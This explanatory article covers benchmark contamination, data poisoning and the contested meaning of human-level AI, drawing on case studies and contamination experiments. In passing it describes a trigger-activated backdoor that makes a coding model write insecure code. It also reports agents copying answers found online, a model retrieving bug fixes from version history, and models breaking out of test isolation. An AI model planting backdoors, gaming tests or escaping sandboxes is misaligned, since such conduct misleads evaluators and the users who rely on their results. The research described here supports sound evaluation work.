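# Why benchmark results for large language models are hard to interpret: contamination, data poisoning and the lack of an agreed definition of human-level intelligence

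## What a benchmark score is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores with almost every release. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt remarks in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that chief executives recite these scores to shareholders. Some readers also take the scores as evidence that models have caught up with people. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) gives the example of the World Economic Forum, which concluded that language models had surpassed humans at several cognitive tasks because they had scored higher on benchmarks for those tasks.

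Fodor thinks the Forum made a mistake, though an easy one to make, because several inferences lie between a score and a conclusion of that kind. Three problems can make these inferences unsound. The first is contamination, in which information about the answers reaches a model by some route other than the ability being tested. The second is data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the model learns something its developer never intended. The third is that researchers have not agreed on what "human-level intelligence" means. Each problem affects a different step, and identifying that step takes some knowledge of how developers train models and how benchmarks turn answers into numbers.

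### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable values, called parameters: anywhere from millions to over a trillion. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the tokens that really did come next get higher probabilities. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training pushes up as

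L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for the parameters. Nothing in the formula separates a chemistry textbook from the answer key to a chemistry test. If the key is in the text, raising L means making the key more probable.

Most of the text used to train a language model comes from the web. Developers often start with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's snapshot of billions of pages. They strip out menus and boilerplate, filter for quality, add books and computer code, and delete duplicates, partly because a model tends to memorise passages that recur. Few commercial developers publish the resulting dataset, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100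 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. For most of the models in the news, nobody outside the company can look up whether a given test item was in the training data.

These stages produce a base model, which only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that it treats an instruction as another passage to complete. It may well answer a question with another question. Supervised fine-tuning changes this by training the model further on a much smaller set of example instructions with good responses, some written by people and some by stronger models. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank two or more answers, a second model learns to predict their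 rankings, and its predictions serve as the ratings.

Mathematics and programming allow a simpler training signal. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program checks each attempt and awards, say, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A similar program scores mathematics and coding benchmarks, so a model can have long practice in a test's format even if it has never seen any of its questions.

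### From answers to a score

Benchmarks are older than language models. Hardt describes the original method as a simple trick: split the data in two, let people do anything they like with the training set, and rank their models on the test set. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the US defence research agency DARPA made this its standard way of judging AI projects in the late 1980s, after earlier researchers had promised a great deal and delivered little. The method depends on keeping the two sets separate. This is difficult with language models because they are trained on a large part of the internet, where researchers also post their benchmarks.

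Answers are hard to score automatically because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Benchmark designers mostly avoid this problem by restricting the form of the answer.

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks a letter and a program compares it with the answer key. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 14,042 such questions on subjects from anatomy to law. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns about 25%, and a score of 30% is only slightly better than chance.

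When the answer is a number or a short phrase, the program can check the final answer alone. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, works this way. The model writes out its working, and the program extracts the last number and checks whether it exactly matches the correct answer. A model can therefore get full marks for a correct number despite faulty working, or no marks for a correct number in an unexpected format.

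Programming benchmarks score a model's code by running it. The model receives a problem, or a bug report from a real software project, and writes a solution, which counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. The tests cover only the behaviour that their writers thought to check.

Exact matching is the most common way to score answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some items. Another language model acted as judge in 17.1%, and human raters in 13.0%.

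Whatever the method, the result is a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, which *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) calls a response matrix. The entries are often 1 for a success, such as a correct answer or a resolved bug, and 0 for a failure. A model's score is the average of its row, so a model that solves 400 of 500 items gets 80%. In tests where the model works through many steps with tools, the score also depends on the surrounding software that lets it search, run code and recover from errors, and on how much computing the tester allows.

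### Four steps from a score to human ability

The reasoning that leads from such an average to a headline about human-level AI goes like this:

1. The model scored X on these items.
2. It would score about X on new items of the same kind.
3. It therefore has the ability in the test's name, such as reasoning or common sense.
4. It therefore matches or exceeds people in that ability.

Freiesleben and Zezulka, who borrow their approach from the theory of educational testing, divide the middle of this chain further, separating performance on other benchmarks for the same task from performance on the task in general. Their main point also applies here. Each inference needs its own conditions, and stronger conclusions need more of them. They compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, an image from the testing theorist Michael Kane, because one failed inference is enough to block the conclusion,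 however sound the others are.

The opening statement reports the result of one test run. Unless the answer key or the scoring program contains errors, it is true, even if the model had memorised every answer.

### New items of the same kind

A benchmark contains a fixed set of questions, but people usually care about performance on the much larger set of questions that could have been in it. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the larger set of similar questions "generalized accuracy".

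If the items are independent random draws from that universe, a score p on n items estimates the generalised accuracy with a standard error of about √(p(1−p)/n). For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 76% to 84%. A two-point lead on a test of this size can therefore be luck. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

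The calculation also assumes that the test items are independent of the model, and the error bar cannot show whether they are. Contamination violates this assumption. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through every question and the other by having the answer key beforehand. Only the first student would be likely to score 92% on a new exam.

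Exposure means that a model has seen an item, or material tied to it, before or during the test. Score inflation is the part of the score that exists only because of exposure. Exposure doesn't always inflate the score, because the model might have solved the item anyway. Suppose a model would score 60% without exposure, but it has seen a quarter of the items, which are of typical difficulty, and gets 95% of those right. Its score is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 95, or about 69%, so the inflation is about 9 points. Making the benchmark ten times longer would shrink the standard error but not the inflation, if the extra items leaked at the same rate.

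What counts as contamination also depends on what the test is for. Angulo and colleagues count earlier access as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score by some means other than the claimed ability. Reading an encyclopaedia is a fair way to prepare for a test of general knowledge, but someone who has already read the solution to a puzzle does not show an ability to solve puzzles by repeating it.

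Inflated scores can still rank models correctly. If every model gained the same 9 points, the order would not change. Hardt argues that rankings have become less dependable with language models, because the models differ in how much test-like material they saw in training. A worse model may rank higher simply because it trained on more of that material.

### From the test to the ability

Even if the items are uncontaminated and the score would hold up on new ones, the model may not have the ability the benchmark is named after. Psychologists faced this problem long ago with intelligence and personality tests, and they use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

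The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense from 2011, shows how a test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes an item in which a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The model must say what "it" refers to. A person pictures the scene and answers that it is the roof. But repaired roofs appear far more often than repaired trees in written English, so a model could choose the roof from word associations alone. A high score would then be good evidence that the model will correctly answer new items with the same flaw, but not that it has common sense.

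Tests can also cover too little. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a "reasoning" benchmark whose questions require only factual recall. Vague definitions make such gaps hard to spot. About 78% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

One form of contamination also affects this step. Training on one type of problem can teach a model to solve every new instance of the template without the reasoning the template was meant to require. Its score then holds up on new items of the same kind but is misleading about the ability. This is one of five routes by which answers leak, and the other four mainly affect the previous step.

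### Where poisoning does its damage

Data poisoning also mostly undermines the inference from a score to an ability, but by a different mechanism. An attacker might add doctored examples to a coding model's training data so that the model writes insecure code whenever a certain odd phrase appears in the file. This behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. If no benchmark item contains the trigger, the model scores the same as it would have without the poisoning, and it would do equally well on a thousand more items from the same source. A customer who concludes that the model writes sound code would still be wrong about files that contain the trigger, which is the situation the attacker intended.

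People sometimes confuse contamination with poisoning because both can involve bad training data, but only poisoning requires someone who intends to change the model without its developer's knowledge. Bean and colleagues expect contamination even when developers act in good faith, because web crawls collect test questions along with everything else. A company that deliberately trains on a benchmark to look good is cheating, but this is contamination rather than poisoning because the company gets the model it intended.

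Contamination and poisoning also involve different material. Contaminated data are usually genuine and often correct. They may be the benchmark items, their answers, or the documents someone used to write the items. Poisoned data are planted or altered, and need not be related to any benchmark. Contamination can occur even when there is nothing wrong with the training data, if a model with web access finds the answers during the test.

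Contamination usually raises a benchmark score. Poisoning may leave it unchanged, though a crude attack that fills the training data with falsehoods could lower it. An implausibly high score gives investigators a reason to look for leaked answers, but an ordinary score from a model with a backdoor gives them no reason to look for a problem. In special cases, contamination and poisoning can coincide, for instance if an outsider planted answer keys on web pages to make a rival's model seem better than it is.

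### The comparison with people

The last step needs a human baseline, meaning the score of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a comparison with one. Even with a baseline, whether a model counts as "human level" depends on which group it is compared with. A model that gets 60% on a medical licensing exam may score higher than nearly every adult but lower than nearly every doctor, and the exam provides no basis for choosing between these comparisons.

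Claims about intelligence as a whole are harder to interpret because they depend on which abilities count, how many of them a model must have, and whether it must match an average person or the best specialist in each. There are several competing answers, many of them attached to the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Ananya reports no consensus among AI researchers even on what machine "intelligence" is. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ananya quotes, warns that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as beating them at that ability. Whether contamination or poisoning occurred is a factual question that an investigator with full access to the training data and the record of the test run could hope to answer. But two people with the same access could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the model has reached human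 level.

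## How test answers reach a model

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to when the leaked information arrives and what it is about. During training, a model can take in the test item itself (direct contamination), the document the item was based on (derivative), information about the later event that settled the answer (temporal), or so many similar problems that it no longer needs the intended reasoning (distributional). The fifth type, acquired contamination, occurs when a model finds answers while taking the test. They list the types in this order because the usual remedy for each one does not prevent the next.

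### The item itself

Direct contamination often starts when someone posts a benchmark online and a web crawler copies the page. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public tally built on a search tool for very large text collections, gives the share of each benchmark's items that appear in open web data. For MMLU, the share was between 9% and 13.5% in each of six Common Crawl snapshots from the first half of 2025. For GSM8K, it was 0.7% in one snapshot and 74.2% in the next, presumably because the crawler had found a copy of most of the dataset in between. Models trained on web data collected a few weeks apart can therefore have very different exposure to the same test.

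Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, distinguish "text contamination", where only the question leaks into the training data, from "text-label contamination", where the answer leaks too.

Developers usually search for leaked test items by comparing n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. If a training document shares a long enough run with a test item, the filter removes the document. This works well on verbatim copies but can miss paraphrases and translations. For example, someone could rewrite "A farmer has 17 sheep and sells 9 of them. How many are left?" as "After selling nine of her seventeen sheep, how many does a farmer still own?" The two versions have no run of three words in common, and a German translation would share only the numerals with the original. Setting n to two would catch the English paraphrase, but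 phrases like "how many" occur in so many harmless documents that the filter would remove much of the training set.

A model that trains on a paraphrased test question and its answer can still do better on the original, because it learns to link the answer to the question's content as well as its wording. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test items brought a fairly small model up to GPT-4's level. Cheng and colleagues write that models trained on foreign-language versions of a test also scored higher on the English original, and that existing detection methods missed this contamination.

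In July 2026, both paraphrased and translated test questions turned up in the training data of Soofi S, an open German-English model from a German research consortium. One of its datasets, QA-base, was supposed to contain paraphrased questions from the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks. Shortly after the release, outsiders who examined the published data noticed that it also contained paraphrased test questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, including the widely reported subset GPQA Diamond. They appeared in English and in machine-translated German.

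Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, who developed the model, confirmed the finding in a revised version of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) and traced it to the label on the GPQA dataset. GPQA contains only test questions, published as a single block. On Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets, that block has the default name "train". The consortium's software selected training data by name, so it included the whole test.

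The developers had tracked benchmark scores throughout the run and noticed nothing unusual. During the late training phase that included QA-base, the GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4. The score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, rose by 18.3 points over the same phase, so an 11-point gain did not stand out. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data in that phase, and the GPQA items were a small part of QA-base. Droste and colleagues concluded that such slow inflation looks the same as real improvement, and withdrew the GPQA scores.

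They also added two safeguards. The software now checks each dataset against a list based on its original publication, which deals with the cause. The second safeguard, an n-gram screen against the consortium's own evaluation suite, looks weaker. It might well have missed these items, since they were paraphrases and translations. It also covers only the benchmarks in that suite, and the same labelling error had let in three outside it, including TruthfulQA. The leak was discovered because the dataset was public.

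Angulo and colleagues count paraphrased and translated test items as direct contamination, even when filters miss them. They classify exposure as direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. Soofi S's exposure meets this criterion because nobody could have paraphrased the questions without seeing them.

### The document behind the item

Test writers usually work from existing material, which a model can train on even if the test questions are kept secret. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private benchmark in clinical genomics whose questions came from published case reports. Those reports are on the web, and a model that trained on them can recall which gene went with which symptoms.

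Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its benchmark CursorBench partly to avoid testing models on tasks they had seen in training. Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that a tool traces finished code back to the request an engineer gave a coding agent. The benchmark uses the request as the task and the code as the reference solution. Many tasks come from Cursor's internal codebase, which Jain thinks makes it less likely that models have trained on them.

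Cursor then developed Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, also known as xAI. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase. It said that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, and that the "exact impact is unclear". Cursor left the benchmark out of the launch chart, removed the data for future models and promised a larger update to the test. However, its product page for the model lists CursorBench among the results.

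This is derivative contamination by the test that Angulo and colleagues use, because the codebase would have been in the training data even if Cursor had kept the list of tasks secret. The category doesn't fit perfectly, though, because the source material for a benchmark built this way can contain the reference solution. If Cursor took the snapshot after an engineer had finished the code for a task, the model trained on the answer; otherwise, it trained only on the surrounding files. The footnote doesn't give the snapshot's date, so readers can't tell how many tasks fall into each group.

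Benchmarks built from public code, such as SWE-bench Verified, are even more exposed to contamination. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce some reference fixes or task wording from memory.

To remedy this, test writers record where each item came from and check whether that source is public. They can also write items that the model can answer only by combining several documents.

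### The outcome that settles the answer

Some test questions require a model to predict something from the evidence available at an earlier date. One example from Angulo and colleagues is a question about which gene causes a disease, based on research from before anyone had identified the gene. A careful test writer could use only those older papers and make sure that none of them was in the training data. But if the training data extend past the discovery, they will include the answer in later papers, reviews and encyclopaedia entries that the test writer did not use.

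A test question can be new even when its answer is in the model's training data. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the model's pretraining data end in January 2026. Suppose that in July 2026 someone wrote a question asking the model to forecast a November 2025 election from opinion polls. No filter could have found the question in the training data, because nobody had written it yet. But the election result would have been widely reported before the data ended, so the model could recall it, even though the question is meant to test forecasting.

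Test writers can avoid contamination by asking only about matters still unsettled at the model's cutoff date. But they have to trust the developer's stated date, which outsiders usually can't verify, and later rounds of training may add more recent information.

### The pattern

A test question written after a model's training cutoff can still follow an old template. Angulo and colleagues cite research in which models did well on newly written mathematical word problems but often failed after the researchers renamed the people, changed the numbers or added an irrelevant clause. The models had seen so many problems of the same form that they could apparently answer the new ones without working through the logic.

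Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use "shallow generalization" to mean that training on material typical of a benchmark raises scores on that benchmark in particular. They studied Olmo 3 because its training data are public, and found material in those data that works like extra samples from major reasoning benchmarks. When they trained models on close variants of some test items, scores also rose on unseen items from the same benchmark, but usually not on related benchmarks.

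One can fairly object that this is just learning. A pupil who has practised fifty problems about trains and can solve the fifty-first has learned something, and machine learning researchers have traditionally drawn training and test items from the same source on purpose. Cheng and colleagues' survey mentions work that lists prior understanding of a task as a cause of higher scores that isn't contamination. Soofi S is also hard to classify. Had its software worked as planned, the model would still have practised on rephrased training questions from 25 benchmarks. The older convention allows this, since benchmark creators publish training portions for that purpose, and Droste and colleagues point to comparable data in Olmo 3 and in Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

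Angulo and colleagues would again say that it depends on the claim, because practice on school word problems is a fair way to get good at them, but a score that comes from familiar templates does not show that a model can reason mathematically. They set no threshold for how much similarity is too much. They propose that, before scoring, the evaluator choose a set of changes that should not matter to the ability being tested, such as new names, new numbers or an irrelevant clause, and then report scores on the original and altered items with their margins of error. A difference between the scores is evidence of distributional contamination only if it is larger than chance would explain, and even then they say it is not proof.

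The procedure is useful, but it doesn't settle the borderline cases. On their account, distributional contamination differs from ordinary bad test design because it is caused by over-represented patterns in the training data, which the procedure doesn't examine. The result also depends heavily on which changes the evaluator makes. Adding an irrelevant clause might cause a model to fail even if it had never seen the template, simply because the problem is now more confusing. Conversely, a model that has mastered a template will easily handle new names and numbers, so it may pass even if it cannot solve a problem that requires the same ability but is structured differently.

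It seems better to treat pattern similarity as a reason to doubt what people conclude from a score than as an ordinary leak. Angulo and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the first three types inflate a score, while pattern similarity changes what the score measures.

### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access may be able to look up test answers that were not in its training data. If an evaluator created an original test and someone posted it online, the agent might find the answers the same day.

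Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often this happens. They gave three Perplexity search agents questions from GPQA, SimpleQA (which tests short factual answers) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts). They logged the pages that the agents retrieved and marked a question as contaminated if one of the pages was a copy of it on Hugging Face. About 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were contaminated, as were about 1% in SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% in GPQA. In one log, the agent had already worked out its own answer, then found the dataset's answer and used that instead.

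On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the contaminated questions for one agent and 20 points higher for another. This gap alone is weak evidence that contamination raised the scores, because the questions that agents can find online may also be easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. So few questions were affected that the overall score would change by roughly half a point at most, which matters only when models are nearly tied. On GPQA the agents gained nothing overall from the copies, and they did about as well with search switched off.

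The 3% figure covers a single website, but questions and answers also circulate in papers, blogs and mirror sites. When Han and colleagues restricted searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA dropped. This suggests that later copies elsewhere had raised the scores, although some later pages may have been good sources. The rate also varies with the search tool. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in these tests, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

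Researchers disagree about which pages count as contamination when an agent finds them. Han and colleagues count a page only if it derives from the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels: search results that reveal the benchmark's name or question numbers, pages that give the context of a question, and pages with both the question and its answer. The middle level includes the original article that a question came from. But a research assistant ought to find that article, so calling it contamination makes sense only if the test was meant to measure reasoning without it.

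A model can also find the answer in the test environment, without searching the web. Coding benchmarks often use real bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the agent's copy of the project may include the version history, which contains the fix. NIST calls this "solution contamination" and judges it against real work, where a programmer facing a new bug cannot look ahead to see how a colleague solved it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI agent to audit test records from SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions.

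Evaluators can remove the history from the files, block internet access and read the record of what the agent did. Angulo and colleagues do not count a prompt telling the model not to look for answers as a safeguard, because the test would then depend on the model following that instruction. Isolation is not a complete safeguard, since models broke out of their isolated test environment in July 2026.

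Acquired contamination occurs during a particular run, so a benchmark's creators cannot rule it out for later users. Angulo and colleagues also distinguish it from tampering with the scoring program, which makes the program accept a wrong answer without giving the agent any information about the correct one. The two problems require different safeguards.

These distinctions are hard to apply consistently. Angulo and colleagues asked two outside coders to read 41 documents, including developers' reports and benchmark papers, and record whether each described safeguards against each type of contamination. They measured agreement on 29 of the documents, excluding mainly those the coders had practised on. For acquired contamination, the coders gave the same rating only 55% of the time. Many of their disagreements were about whether the category applied at all, that is, whether the model could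 access information beyond what it had learned in training. For derivative and distributional contamination, they agreed 79% of the time for each, mostly because hardly any document mentioned either type. Angulo and colleagues have since tightened the rules for borderline cases but have not yet tested the new versions.

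## How much exposure raises a score

Take again a model that can solve 60% of a benchmark's items by itself and gets 95% of leaked items right. If 20% of the items have leaked, its score is

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67%

The extra 7 points are score inflation. A clean model that can solve 67% of the items gets the same score. A clean model that can solve 64% is 4 points better than the contaminated one, but a leaderboard would place it 3 points lower.

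If e is the exposed share of the items, a the model's accuracy without exposure and m its accuracy on exposed items, the score is (1 − e)a + em, and exposure inflates it by e(m − a). The inflation therefore depends on the model's accuracy without exposure. If one item in five leaks and the model answers 95% of the leaked items correctly, the leak adds 7 points to a model that would have scored 60%, but only 1 point to a model that would have scored 90%.

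An evaluator who knew which items had leaked could drop them and calculate the 60% from the rest, but only if exposure to some items doesn't affect performance on the others. The formula also treats exposure as all or nothing, although an item may appear in the training data once or a thousand times. Researchers have tested both assumptions by deliberately leaking test items and measuring the effect.

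### The number of copies

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on educational web pages mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The test set has 5,000 problems with worked solutions. The models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. The copies replaced web text, so the total amount of training stayed the same for each size. The models had to write out a solution, and a program checked the final answer.

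With up to about 10 copies, the models did little better than uncontaminated ones, which could solve almost nothing. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply towards the maximum. Larger models also gained more from a given number of copies.

A hundred copies is a lot of contamination for models this small. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 6.9 billion tokens for the largest. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so a hundred copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data and about 20% of the smallest's. Reaching 2% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining would take more than 80,000 copies. It isn't clear whether the number of copies or their share of the training data matters more for memorisation, though Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the share may explain some conflicting results in the field.

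They also found a scoring error unrelated to contamination. A widely used evaluation program gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%, because it removed a formatting mark that it needed to find the answers. The program's developers have since fixed the error, but anyone who used the affected MATH scorer before August 2025 may have reported scores that were too low.

### What "below the irreducible error" means

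Besides scoring the answers, Schaeffer and colleagues measured each model's loss on the reference solutions. Loss is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. For each number of copies R, they fitted a curve to the results from the five model sizes:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

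Here C is the amount of computing used in training. The second term shrinks towards zero as C grows, so E, called the irreducible error, is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing.

The fitted E was 3.594 for uncontaminated training and 0.0347 with 316 copies. A loss of 3.594 corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 2.7%, and a loss of 0.0347 corresponds to about 97%.

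A single copy brought nearly all the models below 3.594. If the curve holds for any amount of compute, a small model that has trained on the solutions once predicts them better than a clean model of any size could. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore write that contamination can help a model more than an "infinite" amount of compute.

The 3.594 is doubtful as a true limit because it comes from extending a curve far beyond five very small models. A limit of 2.7% per token is also hard to believe for mathematical writing, since much of a worked solution repeats or rearranges the line before. The safer conclusion is that one copy of the test measurably changed the models' predictions, but it took closer to 100 copies to noticeably change their scores.

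### What happens to memorised solutions afterwards

Training usually continues well after a model is first exposed to a leaked test. Schaeffer and colleagues extended training by up to 16 times with fresh web text while keeping the number of copies of the test fixed. This lowered the loss on MATH for clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones, because the copies became a smaller share of the training data. More fresh data began to raise the loss at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter models and at only 1 copy for the 93-million-parameter models.

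Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems reduced the test loss for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, made no difference at 10, and increased the loss above that. The contaminated models did learn something from fine-tuning, since most of them got better at predicting solutions to altered problems. But they also forgot some of the memorised text, and for models this small the forgetting outweighed the learning. When a contaminated model's test result gets worse after fine-tuning, the new result may just be a more accurate measure of its ability, although a developer would normally suspect that the fine-tuning had damaged the model.

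Scores also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. With 1,000 copies in the training data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40, to the level of an uncontaminated model. With 10 copies or fewer, the same change only halved an already tiny score.

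Long solutions are harder to recite than short ones because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorized text. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time but a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. The experiment showed a similar pattern. For the largest model trained with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by about 45% on problems with solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on problems with 400-token solutions.

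Real models don't have a constant error rate, because a memorised passage becomes easier to continue the further the model gets into it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token t as roughly E + A·t^(−α), with new values for E and α. The chance of reproducing all T tokens is then about

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α))

If E is well above zero, every extra token multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, and the model has almost no chance of completing a long solution. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the model can recite passages of moderate length, but its chance of success falls towards zero as they get longer. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the losses add up to a finite total, so the model has a fair chance of finishing a solution of any length. Temperature changes α to roughly α divided by the temperature, which is why a model can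 recite long solutions at a low temperature but fail to finish them at a temperature of 1.

One-letter answers do not have this fragility, so the same leak may raise scores more on a multiple-choice test than on a test that requires long solutions.

### The same task with and without exposure

When a model has trained on leaked items, nobody can observe how it would have scored without them. Comparing its scores on leaked and unleaked items has the same weakness as it had with the search agents, because the leaked items may be easier. Singh (2026) avoids this problem in *LeakScale* by leaking each task to one version of a model but not to another.

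The experiment uses 2,048 newly written tasks, half of them SQL database queries and half short Python programs. Each program has a missing value, such as the threshold in a filter. The model gets the task, a meaningless key and four possible values, and has to choose one. A private list links each key to its correct value. Nobody can work out the link from the task, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess and should get 25%. Before testing any model, Singh ran all four versions of every program on hidden data and kept only tasks where exactly one version gave the right output every time.

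He then trained two adapters for each model and programming language. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behaviour while the original parameters stay fixed. Adapter A learned the private links for half of the tasks and adapter B those for the other half. For each task f, the effect of exposure is the accuracy of the adapter that saw the link minus the accuracy of the adapter that did not. The overall effect is the average over all N tasks:

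τ = (1/N) Σ (Y_exposed(f) − Y_unexposed(f))

Each Y is the fraction of 16 attempts that were correct. Task difficulty cancels out because the same task appears on both sides. The general effect of training also cancels out, because both sides use a trained adapter.

Singh ran this test on Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, open models with 7 billion and 31 billion parameters. He also tested the models on a paraphrase of each task and on a version with renamed tables, columns or data fields.

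| Model and task type | Unexposed accuracy | Exposed accuracy | Gain (points) | Gain on paraphrase | Gain after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Every 95% confidence interval for the gains excludes zero. Since the unexposed adapters scored at chance, 25%, any accuracy well above that must come from exposure.

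The sizes of the gains are less informative, because they depend on how Singh trained and ran the adapters. Each adapter saw every link in two formats, 32 times each, and these examples made up between 8% and 19% of its training data. Running the adapters at less than half strength, and at temperatures of 0.7 or, for Gemma on SQL, 1.8, probably kept recall from being almost perfect after so much repetition. He fixed these settings before the main experiment, so he did not pick them to produce a particular result, but different settings would have given different gains. He also trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks, so the confidence intervals don't show how much the results would vary if he repeated the training. He describes the result as the effect of this particular training regime, and it doesn't justify subtracting 3 to 11 points from a published score.

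### Why rewording removed one gain and not the other

In *LeakScale*, paraphrasing the tasks made almost no difference, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it removed the gains from contamination. They reworded the MATH problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers and answers while keeping the wording. In both cases, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones, solving at most 0.04% of the problems even after training on 316 copies. They conclude that the gains came from verbatim memory.

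Part of the explanation is that the two experiments leaked different things. The small models had learned long strings of text in which the solution followed the exact wording of the problem. When the wording changed, the text they had memorized no longer matched, and they lacked the mathematical ability to solve the problem without it. Singh's adapters learned a short fact, that a certain key goes with a certain value. His paraphrases kept the key and the four choices, so the model could ignore the rest of the task and still answer correctly. The model also had to produce only one value, rather than hundreds of tokens of working.

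An experiment with ordinary mathematics problems suggests that this isn't the whole story. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, fine-tuned models on 660 of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, the collection of grade-school word problems. For Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, the average score rose by about 32 points, from roughly 22% to 54%. If accuracy on the other half of the questions stayed at 22%, the mixture formula implies that the model solved about 87% of the leaked ones. (The contaminated model also had an extra round of training, so exposure may not account for every point.)

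Hou and colleagues then repeated the leak with paraphrased questions, keeping the numbers and the original worked answers, and tested the models on the original wording. For each question, they measured how far the chance of a correct answer moved from the clean model's, giving equal weight to questions at each level of difficulty. For Llama 2, this distortion was 33 points when the original questions leaked and 25 points when only paraphrases did. For Pythia 12B, it was 21 and 19 points. Much of the effect of exposure therefore survived the change of wording. These figures aren't gains, because they count movement in both directions and include some sampling noise.

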